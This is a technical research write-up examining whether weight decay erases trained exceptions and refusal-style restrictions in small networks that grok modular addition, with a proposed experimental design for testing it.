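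Freezing the features also protected the stored facts from weight decay, which acted only on the output layer. When Farné and colleagues applied weight decay to all the weights, the deeper networks again kept the facts while becoming more accurate on cats and dogs, but several of those runs ended before training had converged.

In the fixed-feature models, the total loss has exactly one minimum for each λ, so the result can't depend on what the model learned first. When a network learns its features, its training history can affect the result, as it did in the break-even calculation.

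## What if the restriction is no longer trained when cleanup begins?

In the experiments on exceptions described so far, the wrong labels stayed in the training set until the end, so training could rebuild whatever weight decay removed. A developer may instead train a restriction early and then move on to other data. Whether the restriction survives then depends on whether its inputs appear in the later data, and with which answers.

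### Three training schedules

Suppose again that a network has learned to answer 5 for the pair (100, 30), where the rule gives 17.

If the pair stays in training with the label 5, the training loss defends the stored answer, which survives unless decay is too strong.

If the trainer drops the pair and it never reappears, no remaining example directly reinforces or corrects the answer 5. The stored answer is still subject to weight decay, side effects of training on other pairs, and competition from the growing Fourier circuit, which raises the score for 17.

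If the pair reappears with the label 17, training also works against the stored answer. In the earlier break-even calculation at λ = 0.0001, the trained answer leads by 2.29, and the exception's pull of about 0.09 just balances decay. Relabelling the pair replaces this with a pull of about 0.91 towards 17, which is ten times as strong and acts in the same direction as decay. The rule answer should therefore win even without decay. But the pull fades once 17 is well ahead, so training alone may leave some of the stored answer in place, with a lower score than 17. Weight decay can then remove what is left.

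The three-weight model from the discussion of Muşat's theorem shows the difference. Its third weight, w₃, had reached 3, which turned the answer to the marked 1 + 1 from 2 into 5. Under very weak decay, further training has these results:

| Later training data | What acts on w₃ | Where w₃ ends | Answer to the marked 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked input, label 5 | training holds it against decay | 3 | 5 |
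| No marked input | decay alone | 0 | 2 |
| Marked input, label 2 | training and decay both reduce it | 0 | 2 |

Without weight decay, the first and third rows would not change, but w₃ in the second row would stay at 3. Weight decay therefore matters most when the trainer simply drops the exceptions.

### How long an unsupported weight lasts

If a weight receives no gradient, AdamW only multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. After T steps, a weight that started at w₀ has the size:

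- w = w₀ × (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, or approximately w₀ × exp(−ηλT)

It therefore takes about ln(1/f)/(ηλ) steps to shrink to a fraction f of its starting size. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula for a changing learning rate, with the average learning rate in place of η.

With the standard grokking settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone halves a weight every 693 steps. The cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues observed lasted 4,600 steps, enough to shrink a weight that training no longer maintains to about 1% of its original size. If a circuit multiplies three such weights to produce its output, the output shrinks to about one millionth of its original size.

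The network's answer changes much sooner. Suppose a stored correction adds 20 to the logit of the trained answer, and the rule answer would lead by 10 without it. The trained answer loses its lead once the correction has halved. With three weights in the product, that takes only 231 steps, and each weight still has 79% of its original size at that point.

At the settings of earlier experiments, unsupported weights would have lasted for very different times:

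| Setting | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve a weight | Steps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* | 0.01% | 6,900 | 46,000 |
| Standard grokking runs | 0.1% | 690 | 4,600 |
| Doshi and colleagues, λ = 5 | 5% | 14 | 90 |
| Doshi and colleagues, λ = 15 | 15% | 4 | 28 |

Once an exception with weights of its own is dropped from training, any λ above zero eventually erases it, and a smaller λ only delays this. An exception that stays in training can survive if λ is below a threshold.

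The formula describes AdamW. Plain Adam with a penalty in the loss also divides the decay term by a running estimate of gradient size. Once older gradients have faded from the optimizer's averages, an unsupported weight therefore shrinks by about η per step, almost regardless of λ. At η = 0.001, a weight of 0.19 would reach zero in about 190 steps, whereas AdamW at λ = 1 would shrink it by only 17%.

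Bordt and colleagues compared the formula with actual forgetting. They trained a 124-million-parameter language model on some benchmark questions up to 144 times each, then continued training on other text at four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget faster, and at each strength it forgot faster than the formula predicts. It also forgot with no decay, so training on new text must have overwritten some of what the model had stored.

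That second cause may be weaker in grokking experiments, which use the same training examples at every step. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh text, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. This suggests that the standard formula is a better guide to a fixed training set than to a stream of new data. It doesn't show that a dropped exception can last indefinitely under decay, since decay in the original run with fresh text was so slow that even the model's starting weights still contributed measurably at the end.

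### Weights that also serve the rule

The calculation doesn't apply to a weight that the Fourier circuit also uses, because ordinary pairs still produce a gradient for it. Xu separated AdamW's updates into gradient and weight-decay parts. In modular arithmetic, the gradient remained active after grokking along the main direction in which the weights were moving, and that direction carried Fourier frequencies.

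Stronger decay also shrinks supported weights much less than unsupported ones. When Xu doubled λ in the network that had grokked the parentheses task, the overall size of its weights fell by only 7% and its accuracy was 0.985. Doubling λ would leave 0.01% of an unsupported weight after 4,600 steps, instead of 1%.

Other memorized answers can keep a weight from decaying in the same way. Suppose the trainer drops the exceptions at epoch 1,400, when memorization ends in Nanda and colleagues' timeline. Weights that serve only the exceptions would shrink to 0.03% of their size by epoch 9,400, when cleanup begins. But weights that also store ordinary answers should last as long as the network uses them to produce those answers, which may be until the Fourier circuit takes over. Some dropped exceptions could therefore last until cleanup and disappear with the rest of the memorizing circuit.

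A shared weight, like a shared neuron, can survive while decay removes the exception stored in it. The decay formula is therefore more accurate for directions, meaning combinations of changes to many weights, than for individual weights. Training preserves the combinations that affect ordinary answers, while decay can shrink the rest.

Sager and colleagues measured how much weight lies in these unused directions, which are the small changes to the weights that leave all the logits on the training pairs unchanged at a given point in training. They call the size of the part of the network's weights along these directions q. In a simplified model where the unused directions stay fixed, they prove that weight decay shrinks q exponentially, at a rate set by λ, unless something other than the loss gradient keeps the weight there.

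Their network had about 89,000 weights and learned addition mod 31 from 60% of the pairs. These pairs have fewer than 18,000 logits in total, so there must be more than 70,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any of them. Dropping one exception from such a training set would free at most 31 more directions, one for each of its logits. The loss had kept decay from erasing the exception along these directions, but decay could now act on them without harming any ordinary training answer.

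Sager and colleagues compared nine ways of turning errors into weight updates, with three runs of each. At the start of training, q was 29.9. It fell to between 5.3 and 8.5 with the methods that led to grokking, and ended between 26 and 135 with those that led only to memorization. One method in the second group added a sideways push in a nearly constant direction at every step. This kept q at about 52, and the network never generalized, even though its weight decay was the same as with the other methods.

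At epoch 300, q already separated the runs that later grokked (all below 22.1) from those that didn't (all above 27.7), even though all 27 runs fitted their training examples and got every unseen pair wrong. The overall size of the weights did not separate the two groups at that stage. But q doesn't predict grokking in general. With ordinary training and a decay strength of 0.0001, q was still 31.3 at epoch 300, yet all five runs grokked.

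These results support the idea that decay removes whatever isn't needed to fit the remaining training data. They don't show how fast it would remove a dropped exception, since every label was correct and q doesn't measure what the unused weight once stored. The experiments also used Adam with decay added to the gradient, so the AdamW times above don't apply to them.

### When the answer itself disappears from training

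The wrong label 5 remains in use after the trainer drops (100, 30), because other pairs sum to 5. A trainer could instead add a 114th answer that means "refuse" and use it only for the restricted pairs. Dropping those pairs would then leave no training examples with that answer, so weight decay would no longer be the only influence acting against the restriction.

With cross-entropy loss, each training example raises the score of its own label and lowers the scores of all other answers in proportion to their probabilities. Once an answer no longer appears as a label, training only lowers its score. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studied this effect in language models trained further on new text, such as Korean. Most of the gradients that lower these scores are tiny, but they keep pointing the same way, and Adam turns a tiny, steady gradient into a step of nearly full size.

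To locate the damage, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, mostly those of words that were rare or absent in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings and didn't impair learning. They also increased the small constant in Adam's divisor for only the output layer, which shrinks the steps taken on tiny gradients. This prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings. Switching off weight decay made little difference in the two models where they tried it.

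In modular addition, this push could easily exceed decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, a steady gradient moves a weight by about 0.001 per step, while decay at λ = 1 shrinks a weight of 0.19 by only 0.00019. The push weakens once the probability of refusal becomes so small that the constant in Adam's divisor takes effect, but the restriction may already have failed by then. An experimenter who saw a refusal answer vanish after training on its examples stopped could wrongly blame weight decay.

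The same force acts on the forbidden answer, 42. The restriction's training pairs all have the label 0, so 42 never appears as a label, and every training example pushes its score down. This favours the restriction on the pairs still in training, but none of them sum to 42. Han and colleagues' results don't settle whether the effect extends to the pairs that do.

### Losing the rule when the data shrink

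A network can also lose a general ability when its training data no longer support it, an effect called ungrokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks to answer all 12,769 pairs mod 113 correctly. They then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each of seven subset sizes, and tested the networks on the remaining pairs.

On the smallest training sets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At intermediate sizes, accuracy on the removed pairs settled in between. With 800 to 1,000 training pairs, for example, some networks still got about 70% of the removed pairs right. Varma and colleagues found similar losses on nine other tasks.

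The networks lost answers to pairs they had once trained on. The trainer had dropped those pairs without adding contradictory labels. The rule still fit every remaining example, but below the critical dataset size, memorizing those few examples takes less weight than keeping the Fourier circuit. Weight decay can therefore remove an ability that is correct on all the remaining data if the network can fit that data another way with less weight.

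A dropped exception has less support than the rule had in these experiments. The rule could survive the removal of most of the table because the hundreds of remaining pairs all supported the same circuit. An isolated exception loses all direct support when its only example is removed. The comparison is imperfect because in ungrokking a memorizing circuit grows and replaces the rule, whereas a network can lose a dropped exception without growing a new circuit, since the Fourier circuit already supplies another answer.

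Networks can lose an ability late in training even without weight decay or missing data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay on an unchanged training set stopped generalizing after about 10⁷ steps. An experiment that drops exceptions from the training data therefore needs comparison runs without decay.

### Deliberate unlearning after grokking

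Relabelling exceptions with the rule answer resembles machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) tested whether unlearning is easier after grokking. They trained image classifiers on ten classes and saved each network before and after a late jump in test accuracy. They applied the same unlearning methods to both versions to remove the influence of 15% or 50% of the training pictures in two of the classes.

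One method makes a network forget chosen pictures by alternately raising the loss on them and lowering it on the others. Making a simple convolutional network forget 15% of the pictures took 5 to 8 steps when the method was applied after grokking, and 15 to 20 when it was applied before. For 50% of the pictures, it took about the same number of steps before and after grokking.

Liang and Li also report less damage to other abilities in the grokked version, but this depends on the network. In a larger residual network, removing 15% of the pictures lowered test accuracy less in the grokked version than in the earlier one under all five methods. In the simple network, the method just described lowered test accuracy by 36 percentage points in the grokked version and 27 in the earlier one. The grokked version still finished slightly higher because it had started higher.

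They attribute the advantage to a clearer separation between the pictures the network has to forget and those it has to keep. Before grokking, the gradients from the two sets pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99 or more on a scale where 1 means identical. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.43 in the residual network and 0.52 in the simple one, so a step that removes the chosen pictures disturbs the others less.

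If modular addition behaves similarly, a grokked network should forget relabelled exceptions quickly and with little harm to the rule. If the trainer only drops the exceptions, the same separation could slow forgetting, because training on ordinary pairs would overwrite them less and forgetting would depend more on weight decay.

But the pictures had correct labels, and a network can often classify a correctly labelled picture without having memorized it. After two of the methods, the grokked residual network's accuracy on the chosen 15% of pictures fell from 100% to about 80%, roughly its accuracy on pictures it had never seen. It had apparently lost what it had memorized about them but kept what it could infer. For an exception to modular addition, the network would infer the rule's answer, so the same kind of forgetting would remove the restriction completely.

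## Does a restriction that follows a pattern survive better than isolated exceptions?

A network can store a pattern once but has to store isolated exceptions one by one. A restriction that follows a pattern should therefore need less weight per example and survive stronger decay. Experiments on conditional rules support parts of this argument, but none compares patterned and isolated exceptions as decay increases.

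### Three restrictions of equal size

Three restrictions on addition mod 113 each cover 113 pairs, the same number as the restriction against answering 42. A 30% training set contains about 34 of each restriction's pairs.

- Scattered: 113 randomly chosen pairs each get an arbitrary wrong answer.
- Input-based: every pair with a = 7 gets the label "refuse", a 114th answer that no other pair uses.
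- Output-based: every pair whose sum is 5 gets the label "refuse".

The weights needed for a patterned restriction and for an isolated exception are easiest to compare in a two-layer network like those in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. Each hidden ReLU neuron adds one weight for input a to one weight for input b, and has no threshold. Suppose a restriction must add 20 to the logit of its trained answer.

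The input-based restriction needs only one neuron. Its input weight for a = 7 is 4.47, its other input weights are zero, and its output weight to "refuse" is also 4.47. The product of the two nonzero weights is 20, the sum of their squares is 40, and the neuron covers all 113 pairs with a = 7.

A scattered exception at (100, 30) needs a neuron that responds to this pair but not to (100, 31) or (99, 30). One solution gives a = 100 and b = 30 equal positive weights and every other number a negative weight of the same size. The neuron then activates only when both numbers match, but the sum of its squared weights is at least 300. Neurons with thresholds could reduce this sum to about 70 per exception, so 34 exceptions would need about 2,400, or 60 times as much as the input-based restriction. Trained networks probably reduce the total further by sharing neurons between exceptions. They can't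 reduce it to that of a single neuron, because arbitrary answers have nothing in common.

The output-based restriction can reuse the sum that the Fourier circuit already computes. Each answer has output weights that pick out the angle of one sum, and "refuse" can take the weights that 5 would otherwise have had. No training pair has the label 5 any more, so the task is ordinary addition with one answer renamed. The restriction therefore needs no extra weights, and weight decay can remove it only by damaging the addition rule.

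The restriction against answering 42 is slightly different, because its replacement label, 0, is also the right answer for other pairs. The output weights for 0 must therefore give a high score at two angles, which they do if the weights for 42 are added to them. With the five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, counted equally, 0 then scores 5.12 on pairs that sum to 0 or 42. On all other pairs it scores at most 3.6, while the right answer scores 5. The sum of squares of the combined weights is only about 2% larger than the total for the two separate sets.

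### Answers that the network never learns

A patterned restriction can also prevent the network from learning the answer that the restriction is meant to suppress. Under the output-based restriction, no training example trains the network to answer 5. A network trained this way from the start never learns the rule's answer, so it can't revert to it and inversion can't happen.

The same is true of the input-based restriction in the two-layer network. The weights for a = 7 get their gradient only from restricted pairs, so the network never learns the angle of 7 in the first position. A transformer normally uses the same embedding for a number in either position, so it can learn that angle from pairs with b = 7. If its refusal faded, it could answer (7, 30) with 37. The network can always learn the suppressed answer to a scattered exception, because it learns the angles of both numbers from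 other pairs. An experimenter who wants to test whether decay replaces a patterned restriction with the rule therefore needs a set-up where the network can learn the suppressed answer.

### The prediction

With the same number of restricted training pairs, scattered exceptions should disappear at the lowest decay strength, and the input-based restriction should disappear at a higher one. The output-based restriction should last until decay is strong enough that the network starts to lose the rule itself.

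In the break-even calculation with half of all pairs in training, the threshold for losing a single exception was λ = 0.00051. About 56 training pairs would have a = 7, and one circuit could handle them all. If that circuit added no more to the weight penalty than the circuit for a single exception, the threshold would be 56 times as high, about 0.029. A real network might lose the rule before decay got that strong.

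### Evidence from conditional rules

Power and colleagues trained transformers on an operation mod 97 that divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x otherwise. The networks generalized within 100,000 steps. They receive each number as an unrelated symbol, so the odd numbers are, to them, an arbitrary list of 48 symbols out of 97. The networks had to learn which operation goes with each y, and they applied this correctly to new pairs. A restriction that depends on the input needs this kind of condition.

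Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found that a transformer also generalized on a rule that gives a + b when a is even and a − b when a is odd. They trained it on 70% of the pairs mod 97 without weight decay, so the result shows that a network can learn such a rule, but not how much weight decay the rule can withstand.

In both tasks, each operation covers about half of the table, so neither is an exception to the other. The restriction on a = 7 covers less than 1% of it.

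Learning several operations at once usually takes more data or time. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a transformer could learn addition, subtraction or multiplication alone from 30% of the pairs, but needed a larger share to learn a mixture of the three. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a transformer with a separate output layer for each of three operations generalized on them at steps 17,900, 24,800 and 30,500. Networks trained on just one of these operations generalized within 5,000 steps.

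The order in which a model learns different operations varies. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), multiplication was learned before addition at every decay strength tested, but it lagged behind in the mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The feature-learning kernel method in *Emergence in non-neural models* learned x + y before x² + y² when an extra input bit specified which to compute. A patterned restriction might likewise generalize earlier or later than the rule it limits, so it could be only partly learned when tested at the moment of grokking.

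### Why the prediction might fail

AdamW could remove much of the restriction's advantage. The factor of 56 comes from the number of examples, and AdamW largely cancels the effect of that number on weights that serve only the restriction. An isolated exception with its own neuron might then survive almost as much weight decay as the restriction on a = 7, although the restriction would still need fewer weights.

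The rule may also override a pattern that is too rare. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tested this with networks that carry out commands on strings of letters. The command "echo remove_first A , B C" normally drops the A and repeats the last letter to give B C C. The experiment used four pairs of commands and changed their meaning whenever the two commands in a pair appeared together, so this example gave A B C instead.

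When these exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer command, the transformer at one point gave the rule's answer on 88% of them, then gradually learned the trained answers. At 0.5% it hardly made this mistake. At 0.01% it was still giving the rule's answer after training converged. The experiment didn't vary weight decay, so rarity alone can keep a model from learning an exception that follows a pattern.

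Those exceptions were harder in one respect than the restriction on a = 7, because each command kept its normal meaning in almost all its other uses, whereas 7 in the first position always leads to a refusal. A narrower restriction, such as refusing only when a = 7 and b is odd, would bring back some of this difficulty, because the model would have to add 7 normally to every even b.

A pattern also helps only if the network can find it. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y mod 97, even when trained on 95% of the pairs. They memorized the answers as if the labels were random. A restriction defined by such a formula would therefore behave like scattered exceptions, even though it follows a pattern. Whether a network can find a pattern also depends on what else it is learning. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*,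 a transformer failed on a² + ab + b² alone but generalized better when it also trained on a² + b² and (a + b)².

Timing matters most for the output-based restriction. Until the Fourier circuit forms, the network can't use the fact that the restricted pairs have the same sum, so it has to memorize each pair separately. If the trainer drops the pairs from training before then, the memorized pairs may be as fragile as scattered exceptions.

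### Architecture decides which exceptions are cheap

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* includes networks that use the same input weights for a and b. Such a network adds the weights for 100 and 30 and gets the same total in either order, so its logits are identical for (100, 30) and (30, 100). If the training set labels the first pair 5 and the second 17, the network can't fit both, however wide it is.

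Tied networks could therefore fit all their wrong labels only if mirrored pairs had the same wrong label. In that case, larger networks generalized better, whereas with ordinary random labels, accuracy on unseen pairs changed irregularly with width. Stronger decay made the tied networks ignore the wrong labels they couldn't fit consistently, which restored good accuracy on unseen pairs.

Tied weights would affect the three restrictions differently. With half of all pairs in training, about half of the scattered exceptions would have their reversed pair in the training set, usually with a conflicting label. The network could store the other exceptions, but it would give the same wrong answer on their reversed pairs. The input-based restriction would fail wherever both (7, b) and (b, 7) are in training, since one is labeled with a refusal and the other with a sum. Refusing whenever either number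 is 7 would work, but this covers 225 pairs instead of 113. Tied weights don't interfere with the output-based restriction because it treats both orders alike.

Ordinary transformers can tell the two positions apart, but they may still favour symmetric restrictions. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations tended to need less training data than closely related asymmetric ones, and suggest that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring positional information.

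### Trained pairs and unseen pairs

A network that keeps a restriction on the pairs it was trained on may not apply it to other pairs. Two networks with the same training accuracy might both refuse on all 34 training pairs with a = 7. If one uses a single neuron that detects a = 7, it will also refuse on the other 79 pairs, but nothing makes the other network do so if it has a separate detector for each training pair.

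Weight decay could favor the general restriction, because the single neuron needs far less weight than 34 detectors. The network might first memorize the restricted pairs and later replace the memorized pairs with the general rule, as it does with addition. If decay removes whatever the training outputs don't need, as Sager and colleagues argue, the network should keep refusing the 79 unseen pairs only if those refusals rely on weights that the 34 trained pairs also need.

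Whether a network extends a pattern to unseen pairs also depends on which pairs are missing from training. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 59 with λ = 2. When a random 20% of the pairs were held out, the networks could reach 100% accuracy. But when the missing pairs formed a 16 × 16 square in the middle of the table, the networks gave patches of wrong answers inside the square, even though about 92% of all pairs were in training. Every number and every sum in the square also occurred outside it, so the failure seems to have come from leaving out a whole block of combinations. A restriction taught only with small values of b might similarly fail for large ones.

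Networks can sometimes extend a rule across larger gaps in the training data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that small transformers inferred cases that training had left out entirely. Accuracy on those cases stayed at its baseline until accuracy on the visible ones was high, and then rose sharply. A network could therefore take longer to apply a restriction to unseen pairs than to trained ones. The ability to infer missing cases could also lead it to apply the addition rule, against the trainer's intent, to restricted pairs that training left out.

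## How could the question be tested on modular addition?

Modular addition allows a direct test because the experimenter knows which algorithm the network will learn and can find it in the weights. The experimenter would train a network on the rule and a restriction together, copy it when cleanup begins, and continue training the copies with different strengths of weight decay, including none. The copies start with the same rule and stored exceptions, so if only those with weight decay lose the exceptions, weight decay erased them.

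### The network and the three restrictions

The base set-up is the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113, 3,830 training pairs and λ = 1. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of code and saved networks, includes a run with these settings. In that run, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. All 40,000 epochs took about 21 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, an L4.

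The restrictions in the previous section need one change, because the patterned ones can keep the network from ever learning the suppressed answers. The experimenter assigns each pair a final symbol, "=" or "≡", once at random. The sum is the same with either symbol, but the restriction applies only to pairs that end in "=". The network can then learn the suppressed answers from pairs that end in "≡".

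Each restriction covers 113 pairs that end in "=", and the trainer labels all of them 0:

- Scattered: 113 pairs chosen at random.
- Input-based: pairs with a = 7 or a = 8.
- Output-based: pairs that sum to 5 or 42.

Each of the two patterns fits 226 pairs. About half of these end in "=", and the experimenter can adjust the assignment so that exactly 113 do. The experimenter excludes pairs that sum to 0, since 0 is the right answer for them.

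All three forms use the label 0 so that they differ only in which pairs they cover. Ordinary pairs also keep using 0 after the trainer drops the exceptions, which avoids the push against unused answers that Han and colleagues found. However, sharing a label makes scattered exceptions somewhat easier to store than they would be with arbitrary answers.

For each form, 34 of the 113 pairs are used for training and 79 are held out. For the two patterned forms, the network's answers on the held-out pairs show whether it has learned the pattern or only the trained cases. Scattered exceptions have no pattern to learn, so the network should give the rule answer on their 79 held-out pairs, which later serve as a comparison group for relearning. A fourth network, the control, trains on the same pairs with correct labels throughout.

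### Copying the network when cleanup begins

The test would train each of the four networks for 40,000 epochs with λ = 1 and the exceptions in place, saving the weights and AdamW's running averages every 100 epochs. The averages matter because a copy restarted with empty ones would take unusual steps at first, and these could damage an exception by themselves.

Training then resumes from the state saved at the start of cleanup, with separate copies each running for 20,000 steps. Each copy gets one of the three schedules (exceptions kept, dropped or relabelled with the rule answer) and a decay strength of 1, 0.3 or 0. That makes nine copies for each form, or 27 in all, plus three for the control.

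One more copy per form keeps its exceptions while λ rises from 1 by 20% every 5,000 steps, reaching about 8.9 after 12 increases. This copy shows at what strength a network loses each form, which three fixed strengths can't do. Even at λ = 1, 5,000 steps are enough for unsupported weights to shrink almost to zero.

Altogether this takes about 940,000 steps per random seed, or a little over eight hours on an L4 at the speed reported by 575-lab. Twenty seeds would take about 165 hours.

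#### Why not compare separate runs?

The usual method is to train one network from the start at each decay strength and compare the results. But besides cleanup, decay also affects whether and when a network learns the rule and how it stores exceptions along the way, so a difference between the final networks could have arisen at any stage.

Timing alone can produce a false result, because weaker decay lengthens the delay before grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, give a formula for the delay under AdamW:

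- delay ≈ log(V₁/V₂) / (2κηλ)

V₁ is the sum of the squared weights at memorization, V₂ is its value when test accuracy rises, η is the learning rate, and κ is a measured correction for AdamW. For a network trained on addition mod 97, V₁ was about 11,900, V₂ about 2,500 and κ about 0.25. The calculated delay is about 3,100 steps at λ = 1 and 10,300 at λ = 0.3. Comparing two such runs 5,000 steps after memorization would therefore mean comparing a network that had grokked with one that had not.

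Two runs can learn different frequencies even with the same seed. 575-lab ran its mod 113 experiment twice with the same seed, data and settings. One network learned four frequencies and the other learned five, because the graphics processor added numbers in a different order and tiny rounding differences grew over 40,000 steps. Copying a single network after its circuit has formed avoids this problem, because the copies start with the same frequencies and the same stored exceptions.

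Rounding can still make two copies diverge later. The original network also continues with λ = 1 and its exceptions kept, so comparing it with the copy that has the same settings measures this divergence. The two should match, and any difference between them is noise.

#### When to make the copy

A copy made before the network learns the rule wouldn't show whether decay erases exceptions. When Truong and colleagues switched decay off as soon as training accuracy reached 99%, none of three networks grokked, compared with three of three when decay stayed on. A network that hasn't learned the rule can't replace an exception with the rule's answer, so its exceptions would survive for that reason alone.

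Nanda and colleagues identified the start of cleanup by looking back over a finished run. A new experiment needs a rule set in advance, and *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) offers an example. It selected a memorizing state from each of five runs by taking the first of five consecutive evaluations, 100 steps apart, at which training accuracy was at least 99.9%. Test accuracy at that state also had to be below 95%.

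A similar rule could define the start of cleanup as the first of five consecutive saved states in which excluded loss, measured on ordinary training pairs, is at least 90% of its final value. Test accuracy at that state must still be below 50%. The network must also give the trained answer on at least 31 of its 34 exceptions, because otherwise cleanup has little left to erase. The network should normally meet this requirement, since wrong labels have a head start in training and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that this advantage grows as they become rarer. Many failures would also be a finding, because they would mean that those networks lost the restriction while the Fourier circuit was forming, before cleanup began.

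Copies trained without decay may stay at a middling test accuracy because remnants of memorization still interfere with the rule. The experimenter should therefore repeat a few of the comparisons from a second copy, made once test accuracy reaches 99%. By then the network applies the rule reliably, and Xu's results on nested parentheses suggest that it will keep doing so without decay.

### What to measure

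The first thing to measure is accuracy, with separate figures for the trained exceptions, the held-out restricted pairs, the ordinary training pairs and the ordinary unseen pairs.

Changing the end symbol also tests whether the network can compute the answer that the restriction suppresses. It can if it answers 0 when a restricted pair ends in "=" and gives the correct sum when the same pair ends in "≡".

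#### Logit gaps

For an exception trained to give the answer 0, the logit gap is the logit for 0 minus the logit for the rule's answer. This gap shrinks as the exception weakens, long before the model's answer changes. Logits tend to grow without weight decay, so the gap should be divided by the typical margin of the correct answer on ordinary training pairs.

A negative gap could mean that the exception is gone or that it is still present but outweighed. To tell which, one can compare the score of 0 with the average score of the other wrong answers, in both the copy and the control network on the same pairs. If 0 scores clearly above that average in the copy but not in the control, a trace of the exception remains.

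The score can also be too low. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught language models the birth cities of invented people, then applied methods meant to make the models forget some of them. Every model that had "forgotten" a city gave it a far lower probability than a model that had never learned it. This points to suppression, because a model with no knowledge of a person should not systematically rank the true city below the others. In the relabelled copies, a score for 0 well below the control's would also point to suppression.

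#### Restricted and excluded loss on the exceptions alone

Nanda and colleagues averaged excluded loss over the whole training set. This average hides the exceptions, because even if each of the 34 had a loss of 10, it would rise by only 0.09. The fix is to run the network on all 12,769 pairs with the symbol "=", rewrite the logits as waves, keep or remove the key frequencies as before, and then average the loss over the exceptions only.

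The most important measurements are excluded loss and restricted loss on the exceptions. Excluded loss, scored against the label 0, stays low as long as weights outside the Fourier circuit store the exceptions. Restricted loss, scored against the rule's answer, is low if the circuit computes the correct sum on those pairs. Both should be low if the network computes the sum and then overrides it. If weight decay then deletes the exceptions, excluded loss rises and restricted loss stays low.

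Excluded loss doesn't work for the output-based restriction. A network can implement that restriction with the same waves it uses to add. Removing the key frequencies then removes the restriction too, so excluded loss is high even when the network follows the restriction perfectly.

The list of key frequencies should include every frequency that is prominent at the copy point or later, because some fade later in training. In 575-lab's run, frequency 6 accounted for 2.8% of the variation in the number embeddings at epoch 9,000 and 0.1% by epoch 15,000, and frequency 25 rose to 7% around epoch 12,000 before it faded. Such frequencies belong to the developing Fourier circuit, but anyone who took the key frequencies only from the finished network would count them as memorization.

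#### Neurons and weights

The IPR of each neuron's 113 weights to the answers shows whether decay removes neurons that don't follow a single frequency. It can miss exceptions stored in rule neurons, so it should only supplement the other measures.

The sum of squared weights can be used to estimate how much weight a network needs to store a restriction. The estimate compares two copies of the same original, both with λ = 1, one that kept its exceptions and one that dropped them. Once the dropped exceptions have disappeared, the first copy's sum should exceed the second's by roughly the amount needed to store the restriction. The comparison is fair only if the two copies have similar logits on ordinary pairs, as in the efficiency measurements of Varma and colleagues.

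Total weight is a poor measure of how fast an exception decays. The κ of 0.25 means that the whole network's squared weight fell at about a quarter of the rate that decay alone would produce, because training was rebuilding many of the weights as they decayed. An exception's own weights could shrink much faster than the total.

#### Relearning speed

If a network relearns lost exceptions faster than it learns new ones, it kept some trace of the old ones. To test this, one could retrain each final copy on its 34 exceptions, mixed with the ordinary training pairs and with decay off, and count the steps until it gives the trained answer on 31 of the exceptions. The same retraining would be run on the control, which has trained for just as long under the same decay but never saw the exceptions. A freshly initialized network would be a bad comparison because it hasn't learned the rule that retraining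 has to override on the exceptions.

The scattered form allows a stricter comparison within a single network. The 79 held-out pairs came from the same random draw as the 34 old exceptions, but the network never trained on them as exceptions. An experimenter could make two identical copies of the network, teach one the old exceptions and the other 34 of the held-out pairs, and compare how many steps each copy takes to learn its set.

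Kaleem's version of the test retrains a model on half of the forgotten facts and measures whether the other half come back. This suits scattered exceptions well because nothing connects one random pair with another, so learning 17 of them can restore the other 17 only if traces of those remained. Since all the exceptions are labeled 0, the answers to some pairs might change simply because the network now answers 0 more readily, and the held-out pairs show how large that effect is.

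Slow relearning can result from suppression as well as deletion. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks stopped using certain rules during further training and later had to relearn them. Relearning the lowest-level rules took longer than learning them from random initialization, because the network first had to undo the suppression. The relabelled copies may behave the same way.

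#### Checking the measures themselves

Kaleem's main point is that a test for deletion needs to be tried on cases where the answer is known. Kaleem used a model that had learned the facts, a model that never had, and models that had to still contain the facts but no longer gave them as answers. To build this last group, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the answers. Tests based on the models' answers could not separate this group from the model that had never learned the facts. They scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Internal measures and relearning scored between 0.65 and 1.

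The same construction works here. We can take a network at the copy point, relabel its exceptions with the rule answers, and train only the weights after the neurons until the network gives those answers. Its neurons still respond to every exception exactly as before. If a measure gives the same result for this network and the control, it can't be used to show that another network has deleted its exceptions.

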